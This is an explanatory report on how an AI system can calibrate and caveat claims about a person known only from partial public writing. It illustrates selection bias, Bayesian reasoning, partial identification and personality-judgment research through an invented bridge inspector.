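# How AI systems should express uncertainty about a person known only from partial public writing

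## What it means to describe a person from partial writing

People now ask AI systems what somebody is like, such as a job applicant, a landlord or the writer of an article. The system usually has only a few posts and comments to go on, and perhaps a remark that a third party remembers. This report calls each such piece of public or recorded material a *trace*, and the description that the system generates from the traces a *profile*. The *subject* is the person described, and the *reader* is whoever receives the profile, often someone who knows nothing else about the subject and has no quick way to check it.

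Karen Doyle, an invented example, inspects bridges for a county government and keeps a professional blog. Someone gives a language model forty of her posts and asks what she is like. The posts cover corrosion, scaffolding, budget cycles and a long dispute with a contractor about bolts, but they don't mention her family, health, politics or weekends. How much should the model claim about Doyle, how confidently, and what should it tell the reader about the evidence?

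### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the model writes a paragraph about Doyle and someone splits it into single claims. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts such claims into four kinds for a related problem, AI assistants that form a picture of their users from what those users tell them. The four kinds fit Doyle's case with little change.

- **Stated by the author.** "Doyle has worked for the county for eleven years." She writes this in one of the posts, and the claim only restates it.
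- **Inferred in one short step.** "She reads German." No post contains that sentence, but several quote a German inspection manual in her own translation.
- **Borrowed from the author's group.** "She is reserved, and happier with numbers than with people." Nothing in the posts bears on this. It is a popular picture of engineers, and Doyle is an engineer.
- **Invented.** "She lives alone with an elderly dog." Neither the posts nor her occupation gives any reason to think so.

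Sun and colleagues use *over-inference* to mean claims about a person that go beyond what the evidence supports. It consists of borrowed and invented claims, and all twelve models they tested produced a good deal of it.

Claims are sorted by whether the person's writing supports them, not by whether they are true. Doyle may well own an elderly dog, but the claim is still an invention, and a model that guesses right about her has no better grounds for its guess about the next bridge inspector. Sun and colleagues applied this rule by having a separate model label each claim using only the facts the user had revealed, so a lucky guess counted as over-inference even when it matched the user's full description. A claim can also restate a post faithfully and still be false, for example if Doyle left the county last spring.

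The hardest distinction is between a short inference from someone's posts and a claim borrowed from a group they belong to. "She has an engineering degree" looks like an inference from the posts. A rough test is whether we would make the same claim knowing only her job title. If we would, the claim is based on the group, not on her posts. "She reads German" passes this test, but the claim about her degree fails it, even though it is very probably true.

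That example shows why borrowed claims are awkward. Some rest on a real *base rate*, meaning how common a trait or fact is in a group the person belongs to, while others rest on folklore. Sun and colleagues grant that such background knowledge is not unreasonable, but object to the step from group statistics to an individual. Much depends on the wording, though. "Most people in her job have an engineering degree, so she probably does" shows where the claim comes from, so the reader can discount it, whereas "She is a trained engineer" gives no source. Under a strict reading of the four kinds, both sentences are over-inference, which seems too harsh for the first. For stored information, Sun and colleagues propose marking each item as stated, as inferred with a link to the evidence, or as generated without evidence. This works for profiles too. For example, "reads German" would link to the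 posts with the translations.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even a well-supported claim about Doyle leaves room for doubt, and the doubt has more than one source.

One question is whether the fact is true. Doyle wrote "eleven years" in a four-year-old post, and she may have rounded up or counted an apprenticeship. She also chose what to put on a professional blog, which shapes what a model can learn from it. A staff page or a newer post might settle a fact like her employment. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) separates uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce from uncertainty that comes from the question itself, such as under-specified context. It recommends looking things up in the first case and declining to answer in the second. A model could look up whether Doyle still works for the county, but "Is Doyle patient?"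 is partly under-specified because it leaves out with whom and when.

Patience is a trait, so calling Doyle patient raises the question of whether she behaves that way across settings. Noba's introductory textbook chapter *Personality Traits* explains that someone high in extraversion should be sociable in different situations and over time. Doyle's posts show her patient with rusted steel and with commenters who ask the same question twice. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) contrasts traits with *states*, which are temporary, brief and externally caused. People want to see a behaviour more often, and in a wider range of situations, before they ascribe a trait than before they ascribe a state. Forty posts show Doyle's patience often enough but not in a wide enough range of situations, and forty more from the same blog would not widen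 that range.

The setting also explains some of what the posts show. A public employee who writes under her own name about whether bridges are safe has strong reasons to sound careful and even-tempered. Almost anyone in her position would sound that way, so her tone is weak evidence about her own character.

The traces may not belong to this person at all, because there are other Karen Doyles. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test of matching people across historical records of the Mongol world, notes that when two people have the same visible name, no further processing of the name can tell them apart. It includes one such pair, who can be separated only by evidence such as their incompatible dates, family ties and political settings. For Doyle, the equivalent evidence would be employer, town and years of activity. Mistaking one person for another can do grave harm. The Canadian fiddler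 Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google, alleging that its AI-generated search summary wrongly tied him to sexual offences. According to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, another man with the same surname committed them. MacIsaac has not yet proven his allegations in court.

Even if a model has identified the right Karen Doyle, she may not have written all the posts herself. Three inspectors might share the account, a press officer might draft the entries, or Doyle might give her notes to a chatbot and publish the result. These arrangements make some claims about her less reliable than others. If Doyle checks a ghostwritten post before it goes out, its facts about her job are probably still right. But its patient tone may come from the press officer or the chatbot, and a model that infers character from that tone would then be describing one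 of them instead of Doyle.

These doubts compound. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the words are Doyle's own, a 0.9 chance that the model is right to read them as patient, and a 0.6 chance that someone patient on a work blog is patient in general. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49. The chance that Doyle is patient is slightly higher, since Doyle could be patient even if a press officer wrote every post. But a claim that looked solid has roughly even odds of being true, mostly because someone patient on a work blog may not be patient elsewhere. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that a model infers from a single kind of writing.

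### The Big Five

"Patient" is also a vague word. Two people who know Doyle well might disagree about whether it fits, and then nobody could say whether the model had been right. Most studies of personality judgment therefore use the *Big Five*, five broad traits that psychologists derived from the words people use to describe themselves and others. The definitions below and most of the examples of behaviour follow John and colleagues.

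- **Extraversion** is an energetic approach to the social and material world, with sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion; an extravert introduces herself to strangers at a party.
- **Agreeableness** sets a warm, trusting and modest attitude to others against antagonism; an agreeable person consoles a friend who is upset.
- **Conscientiousness** is the control of impulses in the service of tasks and goals, such as planning, following rules and thinking before acting; a conscientious person arrives on time and does not leave dirty dishes for days.
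- **Neuroticism** sets anxiety, sadness and tension against an even temper; someone high in it gets upset when another person is angry with her.
- **Openness** is the breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life; an open person learns things for the pleasure of it.

Researchers usually measure these traits by questionnaire. In the Big Five Inventory, which John and colleagues reprint, people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "Does a thorough job", and their score on a trait is the average of their ratings for eight to ten statements. A judgment based on someone's writing can be checked against this score, but the score is a self-description, not a direct measure of the person.

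John and colleagues stress that the five traits are the broadest level of description, and that personality does not reduce to them. Each covers narrower traits, or *facets*. The short questionnaire in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* divides conscientiousness into organization, productiveness and responsibility. Doyle's published inspection checklists are relevant to organization, but calling her conscientious because of them requires a further inference, from one facet to the whole trait. Most of the behaviour in the list above happens at parties, in kitchens and among friends, and a blog about bridges would not show it.

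### Stating and scoring confidence

If "Doyle is patient" has about an even chance of being true, a good profile should convey that. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. A model is calibrated at 70 per cent if 70 per cent of the claims it makes with that confidence, about Doyle and a thousand other subjects, are true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, since any single claim about Doyle is either true or false.

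Calibration alone is a low bar. A model that attaches the same 70 per cent to everything, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated and gives the reader no help in telling its good claims from its bad ones, a point that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes about confidence scores in general. The *Brier score* is more demanding. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. For a claim made at 90 per cent:

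If true: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
If false: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A confident claim scores well if it is true and badly if it is false. If claims like the one about Doyle's patience are true half the time, stating them at 0.9 gives an average score of 0.41, while stating them at 0.5 gives 0.25 (lower is better). In general, if a claim has probability p of being true and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model can remove the first term by stating the probability the evidence warrants, but reducing the second term requires better evidence.

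The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrates it with ten forecasts of rain. Brier's scale ran from 0 (perfect) to 2 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain"; the version now common runs from 0 to 1. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19.

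Brier advised forecasters without skill to state the usual frequency of rain rather than announce whichever weather is more common. The same advice applies to a model that has only Doyle's occupation to go on. If 60 per cent of bridge inspectors are more reserved than the average person, the model should give a probability of 0.6 that Doyle is too, which has an expected score of 0.24 on the modern scale. Flatly asserting that she is reserved amounts to giving a probability of 1, which has a worse expected score of 0.40.

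Profiles seldom consist of numbers, and readers see only the wording. A *hedge* is a word or number that marks how likely a single claim is, such as "probably" or "about 60 per cent". (Brier used "hedging" to mean a forecaster's attempt to game the scoring system.) A *caveat* describes the limits of the evidence behind the profile, for example that it rests on forty posts from a work blog. A profile can have one without the other. "She is probably patient" has a hedge, but a reader who does not know about the blog cannot tell that the doubt is mostly about her life outside work. If a caveat at the top is followed by ten flat assertions, the reader has to guess which of them it weakens. Hedging everything does not help either, because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that hedges on every response gives no useful signal.

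*Abstention* is declining to make a claim because the evidence is too weak. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusing to answer a query but also counts expressions of uncertainty as a form of it. The narrower meaning is more useful for profiles, because a reader can act on "she is probably patient" but not on silence about her patience. A system can also abstain on only part of a profile. If asked about Doyle, it might reasonably report that by her own account she had worked for the county for eleven years when she wrote the post, that she reads German, and that she writes patiently about technical matters. It would put the odds that she is as patient elsewhere at roughly even, mention that all of this comes from forty posts on a professional blog, and decline to describe her home life.

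## How selection changes what writing shows about its author

Doyle's forty posts are a small part of everything she has said and written. Most of her remarks went into conversations and emails, and she, her readers and software sorted the rest before a model saw any of it. A *selection effect* is the distortion that arises when this sorting is related to what one wants to know. If Doyle throws away whatever she writes in a temper, for example, the remaining posts make her look more patient than she is. A server fault that destroys every third post also leaves a model with less evidence about her patience, but it doesn't make her look more patient.

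### Selection in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a trait and one published text, it comes to this:

P(trait, given the text the model sees) ∝ P(trait) × P(such a person writes the text) × P(the text is then published and reaches the model)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for each possibility, such as patient and impatient, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first factor is the base rate, the second is what people usually mean when they call a text revealing, and the third is selection.

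Suppose someone leaves a rude comment under one of Doyle's posts, and the model finds a patient reply from her. Half the people in her position are patient, say, and a patient person would write such a reply with probability 0.8, an impatient one with probability 0.4. On those figures alone the chance that Doyle is patient rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But perhaps a patient Doyle would give little thought to who sees her replies, and would send half of them by private email, while an impatient Doyle, who knows her weakness, would make sure to post every patient reply she manages. Then the sums are:

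Patient: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20
Impatient: 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.20

The chance that Doyle is patient is back at 0.5. Her reply is authentic and patient, but it is no evidence that she is a patient person. A model that leaves out the last factor treats a reply Doyle chose to display as if she had not selected it.

Philosophers call the general principle the requirement of total evidence. Kotzen writes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers accept some version of it, and that the total evidence often includes background information about how someone collected the evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to include that information in the calculation. The standard example is the physicist Arthur Eddington's fishing net. If small fish slip through the mesh, a catch of large fish is no reason to think that the lake holds no small ones.

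### The filters, in order

The last factor is itself a product, because a text has to pass several filters before a model reads it.

Writers first select what to show by choosing their topics. Doyle writes about corrosion and not about her marriage, so some parts of her life don't appear in her writing at all. People also choose what to show within a topic. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1956) compared ordinary conduct to a theatrical performance in which people play down whatever does not fit an ideal version of themselves and their work. Audiences see an end product that is "finished, polished, and packaged", such as an urbane scholarly book that shows no sign of the author's feverish work on the index. Goffman adds that when two standards conflict, people tend to sacrifice the one whose loss they can hide. Readers of Doyle's blog can see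 whether she posts every Monday, but they can't easily see how carefully she checked the figures.

The second filter is the audience and the platform where it gathers. Goffman uses *audience segregation* to mean keeping the people who see you in one role away from those who see you in another. He quotes William James on the youth who is demure before his parents and teachers but swears like a pirate among his friends. Audiences often assume that the character they see is the whole person, partly because this saves them effort. A profile of Karen Doyle that treats her work blog as showing the whole person rests on the same assumption.

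An observer has some protection against this when meeting someone face to face. In the 1959 edition of his book, Goffman distinguishes the expressions a person *gives*, mainly in words, from those a person *gives off*, which seem less deliberate. On a Shetland island, a crofter's wife would listen to a guest praise her cooking while watching how fast he ate. Goffman thought the observer usually keeps the advantage, however skilled the performer. Published writing removes much of that advantage, because Doyle can revise a post until the tone is right and the model never sees the drafts. The model has only weaker signs of the same sort, such as the hour she posts or the comments she leaves unanswered.

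People also delete posts after publishing them, though less consistently. *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2017) takes up the sociologist Bernie Hogan's point that old posts are more like an exhibition than a performance, because they stay on display after the occasion has passed. People can edit, hide or delete them, but doing so for a long history is an enormous amount of work. So an author has probably removed the old posts that caused trouble and forgotten the others. The paper's prototype computed separate personality profiles from a user's public, friends-only and private posts. The user could then compare the impressions that different audiences would get, which a model that reads only the public posts cannot do.

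Other people preserve some of what a person writes by quoting it, taking screenshots or remembering it, and what they keep is more likely to be striking than typical. Reviews, which may be the main public traces of a landlord or a plumber, can be skewed in either direction. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, suspect that the most disgruntled customers are over-represented among reviewers in general. But they also cite figures from the auction site eBay, where only half of buyers left feedback and less than 1 per cent of it was negative. Researchers attribute this to buyers wanting to be nice and fearing that the seller would retaliate.

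Search ranking then determines which of the surviving pages a system finds. It favours pages that have attracted attention and pages that match the query, so someone who searches for "Karen Doyle dispute" will mostly find pages about the bolts. The last filter is the limited length of the model's input. A system that keeps only the newest posts will miss how Doyle wrote ten years ago. One that picks the passages closest in wording to the question "Is she impatient?" will tend to pick passages about impatience and may leave out forty calm posts about rust.

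### Tone: why more posts do not help

Doyle's opponent in the dispute about bolts, the contractor, can serve as a numerical example. Suppose he comments on a local news site and is combative in 10 per cent of the remarks he drafts. He publishes half of the combative ones, and only a tenth of the calm ones, which hardly seem worth posting. Out of a thousand drafts:

Combative: 100 drafted, 50 published
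Calm: 900 drafted, 90 published

Of the 140 published comments 50 are combative, or about 36 per cent, though the true rate is 10.

In this case the chance of publication depends only on the tone of the remark. For one particular draft, that chance is the same whatever the contractor's character, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. It doesn't cancel for a collection that contains only published comments, because we then have to divide by the chance that a randomly chosen draft of his is published (0.14 here), which would be higher if he were more combative.

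A model with forty of these comments would typically estimate a rate of about 36 per cent, give or take 15 percentage points. With a thousand comments, the estimate would still be about 36 per cent, but the margin would shrink to 3 points. The additional comments reduce only random error, so the model becomes more confident in a figure that is more than three times the true rate.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Using a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng calculated that if some voters were very slightly less likely to respond than others, more than two million responses could be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that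 two surveys in India in 2021 overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with the official record. The survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was further off than the one with 2,700.

Statisticians describe the contractor's unpublished remarks as data *missing not at random*, a classification that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls data *missing completely at random* if every case has the same probability of being missing, which was true of the server fault. Data are *missing at random* if that probability depends only on things one can still observe. For example, the news site might have lost half its comments on sport but kept an index of their topics. If tone played no part in the loss, one could give the surviving sports comments double weight. Data are missing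 not at random if the probability still depends on the missing values themselves, even after allowing for everything observable. The contractor's remarks fit this definition because they are missing due to their calm tone, which nobody can observe.

Rubin also worked out when a Bayesian may ignore the process that removed the data. The data must be missing at random, and the parameter of that process must be "distinct" from the quantity of interest, which means roughly that learning about one would reveal nothing about the other. With people, this second condition is doubtful too, because someone who readily publishes his quarrels may count as combative for that reason. The sentence "About a third of his published comments on this site are combative" needs no correction when applied to the contractor. The error arises when a reader infers from those comments how combative he is.

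### Partial identification

There is seldom enough evidence to establish that the contractor publishes combative remarks exactly five times as readily as calm ones, but knowing that the ratio lies between 1 and 5 still narrows the answer. The contractor has published 5 combative comments for every 9 calm ones. If the ratio is 1, the true proportion is also 5 to 9, so 36 per cent of the contractor's remarks are combative. If the ratio is 5, the true proportion is 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. The real rate lies between 10 and 36 per cent, and further comments from the same site cannot show where.

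Economists call this *partial identification*. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, objects to the usual habit of adding assumptions until the data yield a single number. Manski starts with no assumptions about the missing part, works out every answer that the data allow, and then looks at how far each assumption shrinks the range. For the contractor, the successive ranges look like this:

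| What one knows about the selection | Possible share of combative remarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even how many remarks he held back | almost 0 to almost 100% |
| He published 140 remarks out of 1,000 | 5 to 91% |
| He publishes one kind up to five times as readily as the other, but it is unclear which | 10 to 74% |
| He publishes combative remarks one to five times as readily as calm ones | 10 to 36% |
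| He publishes both kinds equally readily | 36% |

The second row comes from assuming first that all 860 unseen remarks were calm and then that all were combative. A profile usually can't give even these bounds, because nobody has counted what its subject left unpublished. Statisticians distinguish *censoring* from *truncation*. In censoring, as KIPAC's *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects* explains, we know that an item exists but have no measurement of it. In truncation, the item leaves no record at all, as is nearly always true of unpublished remarks.

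The third and fourth rows differ only in whether one knows the direction of the filter, and knowing it removes more than half of the range. The single figure in the last row depends on an assumption that the published comments could never refute. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example with six items, each with a value between 0 and 1. The researcher sees only three of the values, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. The average of all six could be as low as 0.05, if the unseen values are all 0, or as high as 0.55, if they are all 1. The true average is 0.417, which is well inside that range but far from 0.1. If the researcher had assumed that the average of the unseen values was within 0.2 of the average of the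 seen ones, the range would have shrunk to between 0.05 and 0.20 and excluded the true average.

Assumptions and outside facts can narrow ranges like these. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, considered 847 students from the Aymara minority in Chile who took a university entrance test in mathematics and scored 502 on average. They asked what the average would have been if every Aymara student had sat the test. If some students were up to nine times as likely to sit it as others, a method by Aronow and Lee gives a range of 410 to 591. Assuming that the scores are spread symmetrically narrows the range to between 426 and 578. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, narrow their ranges with outside facts, such as how many people responded to a survey. For the contractor,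 a full transcript of a council meeting where he spoke would be such a fact. He could not leave out the calm parts, so a model might learn more about his temper from thirty remarks in the transcript than from another thousand comments.

### Silence

Doyle's posts never mention children. Suppose half the people of her age are parents, and a parent would mention a child somewhere in forty posts about bridges with probability 0.3. Silence then has a probability of 0.7 if she is a parent and 1 if she is not, and the chance that she is a parent becomes:

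(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

If she kept a diary of her daily life instead, a parent might mention a child with probability 0.95. If the diary never mentions one, the same calculation puts the probability that she is a parent at about 0.05. Silence about children is therefore strong evidence in the diary, though it barely changes the estimate on the work blog.

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychological study of how people learn from things that fail to happen, uses Bayes' rule to derive the same principle, that an absence is more informative the less it was expected. *The epistemology of absence based inference* takes a related idea, *epistemic coverage*, from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A source has epistemic coverage of a subject if it would usually pass on a fact about that subject when there is one. Doyle's blog has good coverage of bridge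 closures in her county and almost none of her family.

The calculation's weak point is the figure of 0.3, which nobody has measured. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as meaning that it is typically not much evidence. Strevens (2008) replies in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that it is typically not *objective* evidence, because the probabilities behind it lack an objective basis. Both descriptions fit Doyle, but even a rough range for the unmeasured figure is useful. If the chance that a parent would mention a child is between 0.1 and 0.6, the chance that Doyle is a parent is between 29 and 47 per cent. A model would be unjustified in writing "she has no children" at any value in that range.

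More posts would help only up to a point. Some parents make it a rule never to mention their children on a professional blog. If half of all parents follow that rule, ten thousand posts that never mention children still leave a one-in-three chance that Doyle is a parent.

### When people can be expected to disclose

Economists have described a situation in which withholding information counts against the person who withholds it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer knows this and assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad, so the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything.

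Dranove and Jin explain the mechanism, known as *unraveling*, for a whole market. For example, if five firms have quality scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and all stay silent, buyers assume that each is average, a 3. The best firm loses by this, so it publishes its score. The four silent firms now average 2.5, so the firm with a 4 publishes too. The average of the remaining firms falls to 2, so the firm with a 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the firm with a 2 publishes. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is 1.

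Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and many markets violate them. One is that disclosure is free. If publishing a score costs a firm the equivalent of 0.6 points, the firm with a 2 will not publish to avoid being taken for a 1.5, because it would gain only 0.5 points. Two firms then stay silent instead of one. Buyers also have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion, but many players in a laboratory game reported in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) were not sceptical enough. Everyone must also agree on a single scale of what is better. Milgrom's model further requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

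Hardly any of this holds for a blog. Having children does not make someone better or worse, no reader expects Doyle to report on it, and a model cannot distinguish a fact she has withheld from one that does not exist. Even good news may go unmentioned. The economist Theodore To (2005) and a co-author show that people with modest achievements can have the most reason to announce them, in which case an announcement makes a person look worse. They tested this by checking whether academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course outlines. If Doyle has won an engineering prize, she may leave it out only because she does not want to seem eager.

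The conditions do hold in some cases. If a job application asks every candidate for an engineering licence number, an empty box is strong evidence that the candidate has no licence, because filling it in takes almost no effort, the employer is looking for it, and a licensed engineer would have no reason to leave it blank. A model may therefore draw a conclusion from the empty box that it should not draw from the blog.

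Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman may show only the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the others are no better than the worst fact shown. Someone who picks five of his own posts, pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a character sketch is in the salesman's position. If the model has evidence of two hundred more posts, it should treat the five as the author's best.

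### Caveats that name a direction

A caveat is more useful when it states how the writing was selected and which way that biases the profile. With a caveat such as "He seems to comment mainly when something has annoyed him, so these comments probably overstate how combative he is", the reader knows to revise the contractor's 36 per cent downwards. For Doyle, the caveat would be that a public employee's signed posts probably make her look more even-tempered than she is elsewhere. On the question of children, it would be that the blog is unlikely to mention them either way, so the estimate should stay close to the base rate. "This profile may not reflect the whole person" is true of every profile, so it gives the reader no reason to revise any particular claim.

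A claim about how someone's public writing was selected needs evidence, like any other claim. Doyle's name and employer are on the page, which is evidence that she is writing for the public. But unless the model has found traces of deleted posts, it has no grounds for saying, even as a caveat, that she deletes her angry ones.

Sometimes two filters bias the evidence in opposite directions. Suppose the model has the forty posts and also a furious email from Doyle that the contractor put online. Her selection of posts probably makes her look calmer than she is, and his selection of the email probably makes her look angrier. Unless the model has some idea of the size of each bias, it cannot determine which is larger, so its estimate of her patience should stay wide.

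## How well people judge strangers from their writing and profiles

Even when people post only what flatters them, their posts may reveal a good deal about them. Psychologists have measured how much, mostly by showing people a stranger's social network page and asking what its owner is like.

### Facebook pages and their owners

The psychologist Mitja Back and colleagues published one such test in 2010, which the journalist Bruce Bower reported on for *Science News*. They asked whether people use their pages to display an idealized self, which gives strangers a false impression, or whether a page is an extension of ordinary social life and shows the owner's real personality.

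The participants were 236 people aged 17 to 22, including 133 Facebook users in the United States and 103 users of similar sites in Germany. The researchers saved each page before mentioning social networks to the participants, so nobody could tidy it up. Participants then described themselves on Big Five questionnaires, first as they were and then as they would ideally like to be. For the Americans, the measure of actual personality also included ratings from four friends. Nine research assistants in the United States and ten in Germany looked at the pages from their own country for as long as they liked and rated the owners.

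The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of ratings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Trait | One observer and actual personality | Average of all observers and actual personality | Average of all observers and ideal self, with actual personality held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
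| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The observers learned only a little about the people they judged. If scores on a trait follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that an observer who judges someone to be more extraverted than average is right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For neuroticism the figure is 52 per cent. Even someone whom an observer places at the edge of the top 2 per cent for extraversion has only about a 70 per cent chance of being above average. Averaging the judgments of nine or ten observers raises the extraversion figure from 58 to 63 per cent. Short questionnaires measure traits imprecisely, so the observers were probably somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest. Still, "she is outgoing" is far too strong a claim to base on one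 stranger's look at her page.

The last column shows whether observers' impressions matched the ideal self. After controlling for actual personality, the researchers found no effect of the ideal self distinguishable from zero, and they concluded that people were not using their pages to promote an idealized identity. That is convincing for extraversion, where the figures are 0.39 for actual personality and 0.01 for the ideal self. For neuroticism they are 0.13 and 0.11, which are too close to tell whether observers' impressions reflected the real person or the ideal one.

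Adriana Manago, a psychologist whom Bower interviewed, called the findings compelling but incomplete. People may flatter themselves when they describe their "actual" personality, and if they flatter themselves in the same way on their pages, observers will seem more accurate than they are. The friends' ratings partly address this problem for the American half of the sample, but the German half had only self-descriptions. Manago also doubted that broad traits capture what students embellish. In an earlier study of 23 students on MySpace, she and her colleagues found that some enhanced their images, for example by editing acne out of a photograph or posting a video of themselves driving a sports car fast.

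Correlations measure how well observers rank people, so they can miss an error that shifts everyone's rating equally. Suppose every page makes its owner look ten points more agreeable than they are. Observers would overrate everybody, but they would rank the owners as well as before, and the correlation would not change. So Back's results are compatible with a good deal of flattery, provided that people flatter themselves to a similar degree. Karen Doyle's posts might likewise exaggerate her patience and still be fair evidence that she is more patient than other inspectors who blog.

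Some people may flatter themselves more than others, though. In *Can you tell who I am?*, Michikyan, Subrahmanyam and Dennis (2014) asked 261 students aged 18 to 30 at a university in Southern California how far they showed their real, ideal or false selves on Facebook, using statements such as "I sometimes try to be someone other than my true self on Facebook". Students higher in neuroticism reported presenting more of their ideal self, deceiving others more, and making more effort to impress others and compare themselves with them. Less extraverted students reported trying out different selves more. But these links were weak. Neuroticism and extraversion together explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the differences between students in any kind of false or ideal self-presentation, and none of the differences in how far they showed their real selves.

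Michikyan and colleagues' results suggest that strategic self-presentation may help explain why Back's observers did poorly on neuroticism, but they don't show that strangers were fooled, because the researchers did not look at anyone's page. Self-presentation can't be the whole explanation, because strangers also judge neuroticism poorly when there is no page to curate. In *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* (2020), judges who saw people at the start of a negotiation role-play did better than chance on extraversion, openness and agreeableness, but not on neuroticism.

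Both Facebook studies used young people, mostly students, at a time when people used social network pages largely to meet friends. The pages in Back's study also included posts by those friends, which the owner could not easily control. A professional blog has few such posts. The observers were undergraduates in the same country as the owners and could presumably tell an ordinary party photograph from a wild one. We therefore can't assume that a stranger would reach 0.25 with a landlord's business page or an engineer's posts about rust.

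### Where a judgment can fail

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model helps explain why some traits are harder to judge than others, and why some kinds of writing are harder to judge from. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* summarizes the model as four steps that an accurate impression requires. The person must give cues that are relevant to the trait, the cues must be available to the judge, and the judge must detect them and then use them correctly.

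For a reader to judge Doyle's patience, she must first do something that depends on it, such as answering a hostile comment. A post that lists bolt sizes doesn't help, since patient and impatient inspectors would write much the same list. Next, the reader must be able to see the behaviour. How she treats a slow colleague in a meeting is highly relevant, but readers of the blog won't see it. The reader must then notice the behaviour, and someone who skips the comments will miss her best replies. Finally, the reader has to interpret the reply correctly, taking into account that she is a public employee writing under her own name.

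The weakest step limits how accurate a judgment can be. A faster and more thorough reader, human or machine, can improve detection a great deal, but cannot make a list of bolts relevant or a private meeting available. The model also fits the results for neuroticism, because much anxiety is invisible to others, while people can rarely be sociable without anyone noticing.

People also differ in how much useful information they give a judge. *Accurate Personality Judgment*, a summary of the model, lists the person being judged as one of four factors that affect accuracy. Well-adjusted people, including those with high self-esteem, tend to give more relevant cues, according to *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* A reader who is usually right about confident writers may therefore do worse with guarded ones, and should be less sure about them.

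All this assumes that there is a fact about how patient Doyle is. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) states this assumption and adds that approximating the truth takes several kinds of evidence. The textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) names two main kinds, agreement between judges and prediction of behaviour. If Doyle, her friends and a stranger all call her conscientious, and she then turns up on time for three semesters of evening classes, the stranger was probably right. Back's study used only agreement between judges, so it doesn't show how well the observers could have predicted anyone's behaviour.

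### Confidence

People tend to overestimate how accurately they judge others, which makes their modest accuracy more harmful. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give in various situations, and attached a probability to each prediction. To check that these probabilities were sincere, the researchers let people in the fifth study choose between betting on their prediction and betting on a simple game of chance. Across the studies, some people made predictions about a student they had just met and interviewed, and others about their own roommate. Both groups consistently overestimated their accuracy, according to a psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

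*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 per cent, over more than 10,000 judgments in this series and a companion series. The figure covers people's predictions about themselves as well as about others. Students who were 75 per cent sure on average, for example, would have been right in 60 to 65 per cent of cases. Since guessing between two options is right half the time, they would have been only 10 to 15 points better than chance while believing they were 25 points better.

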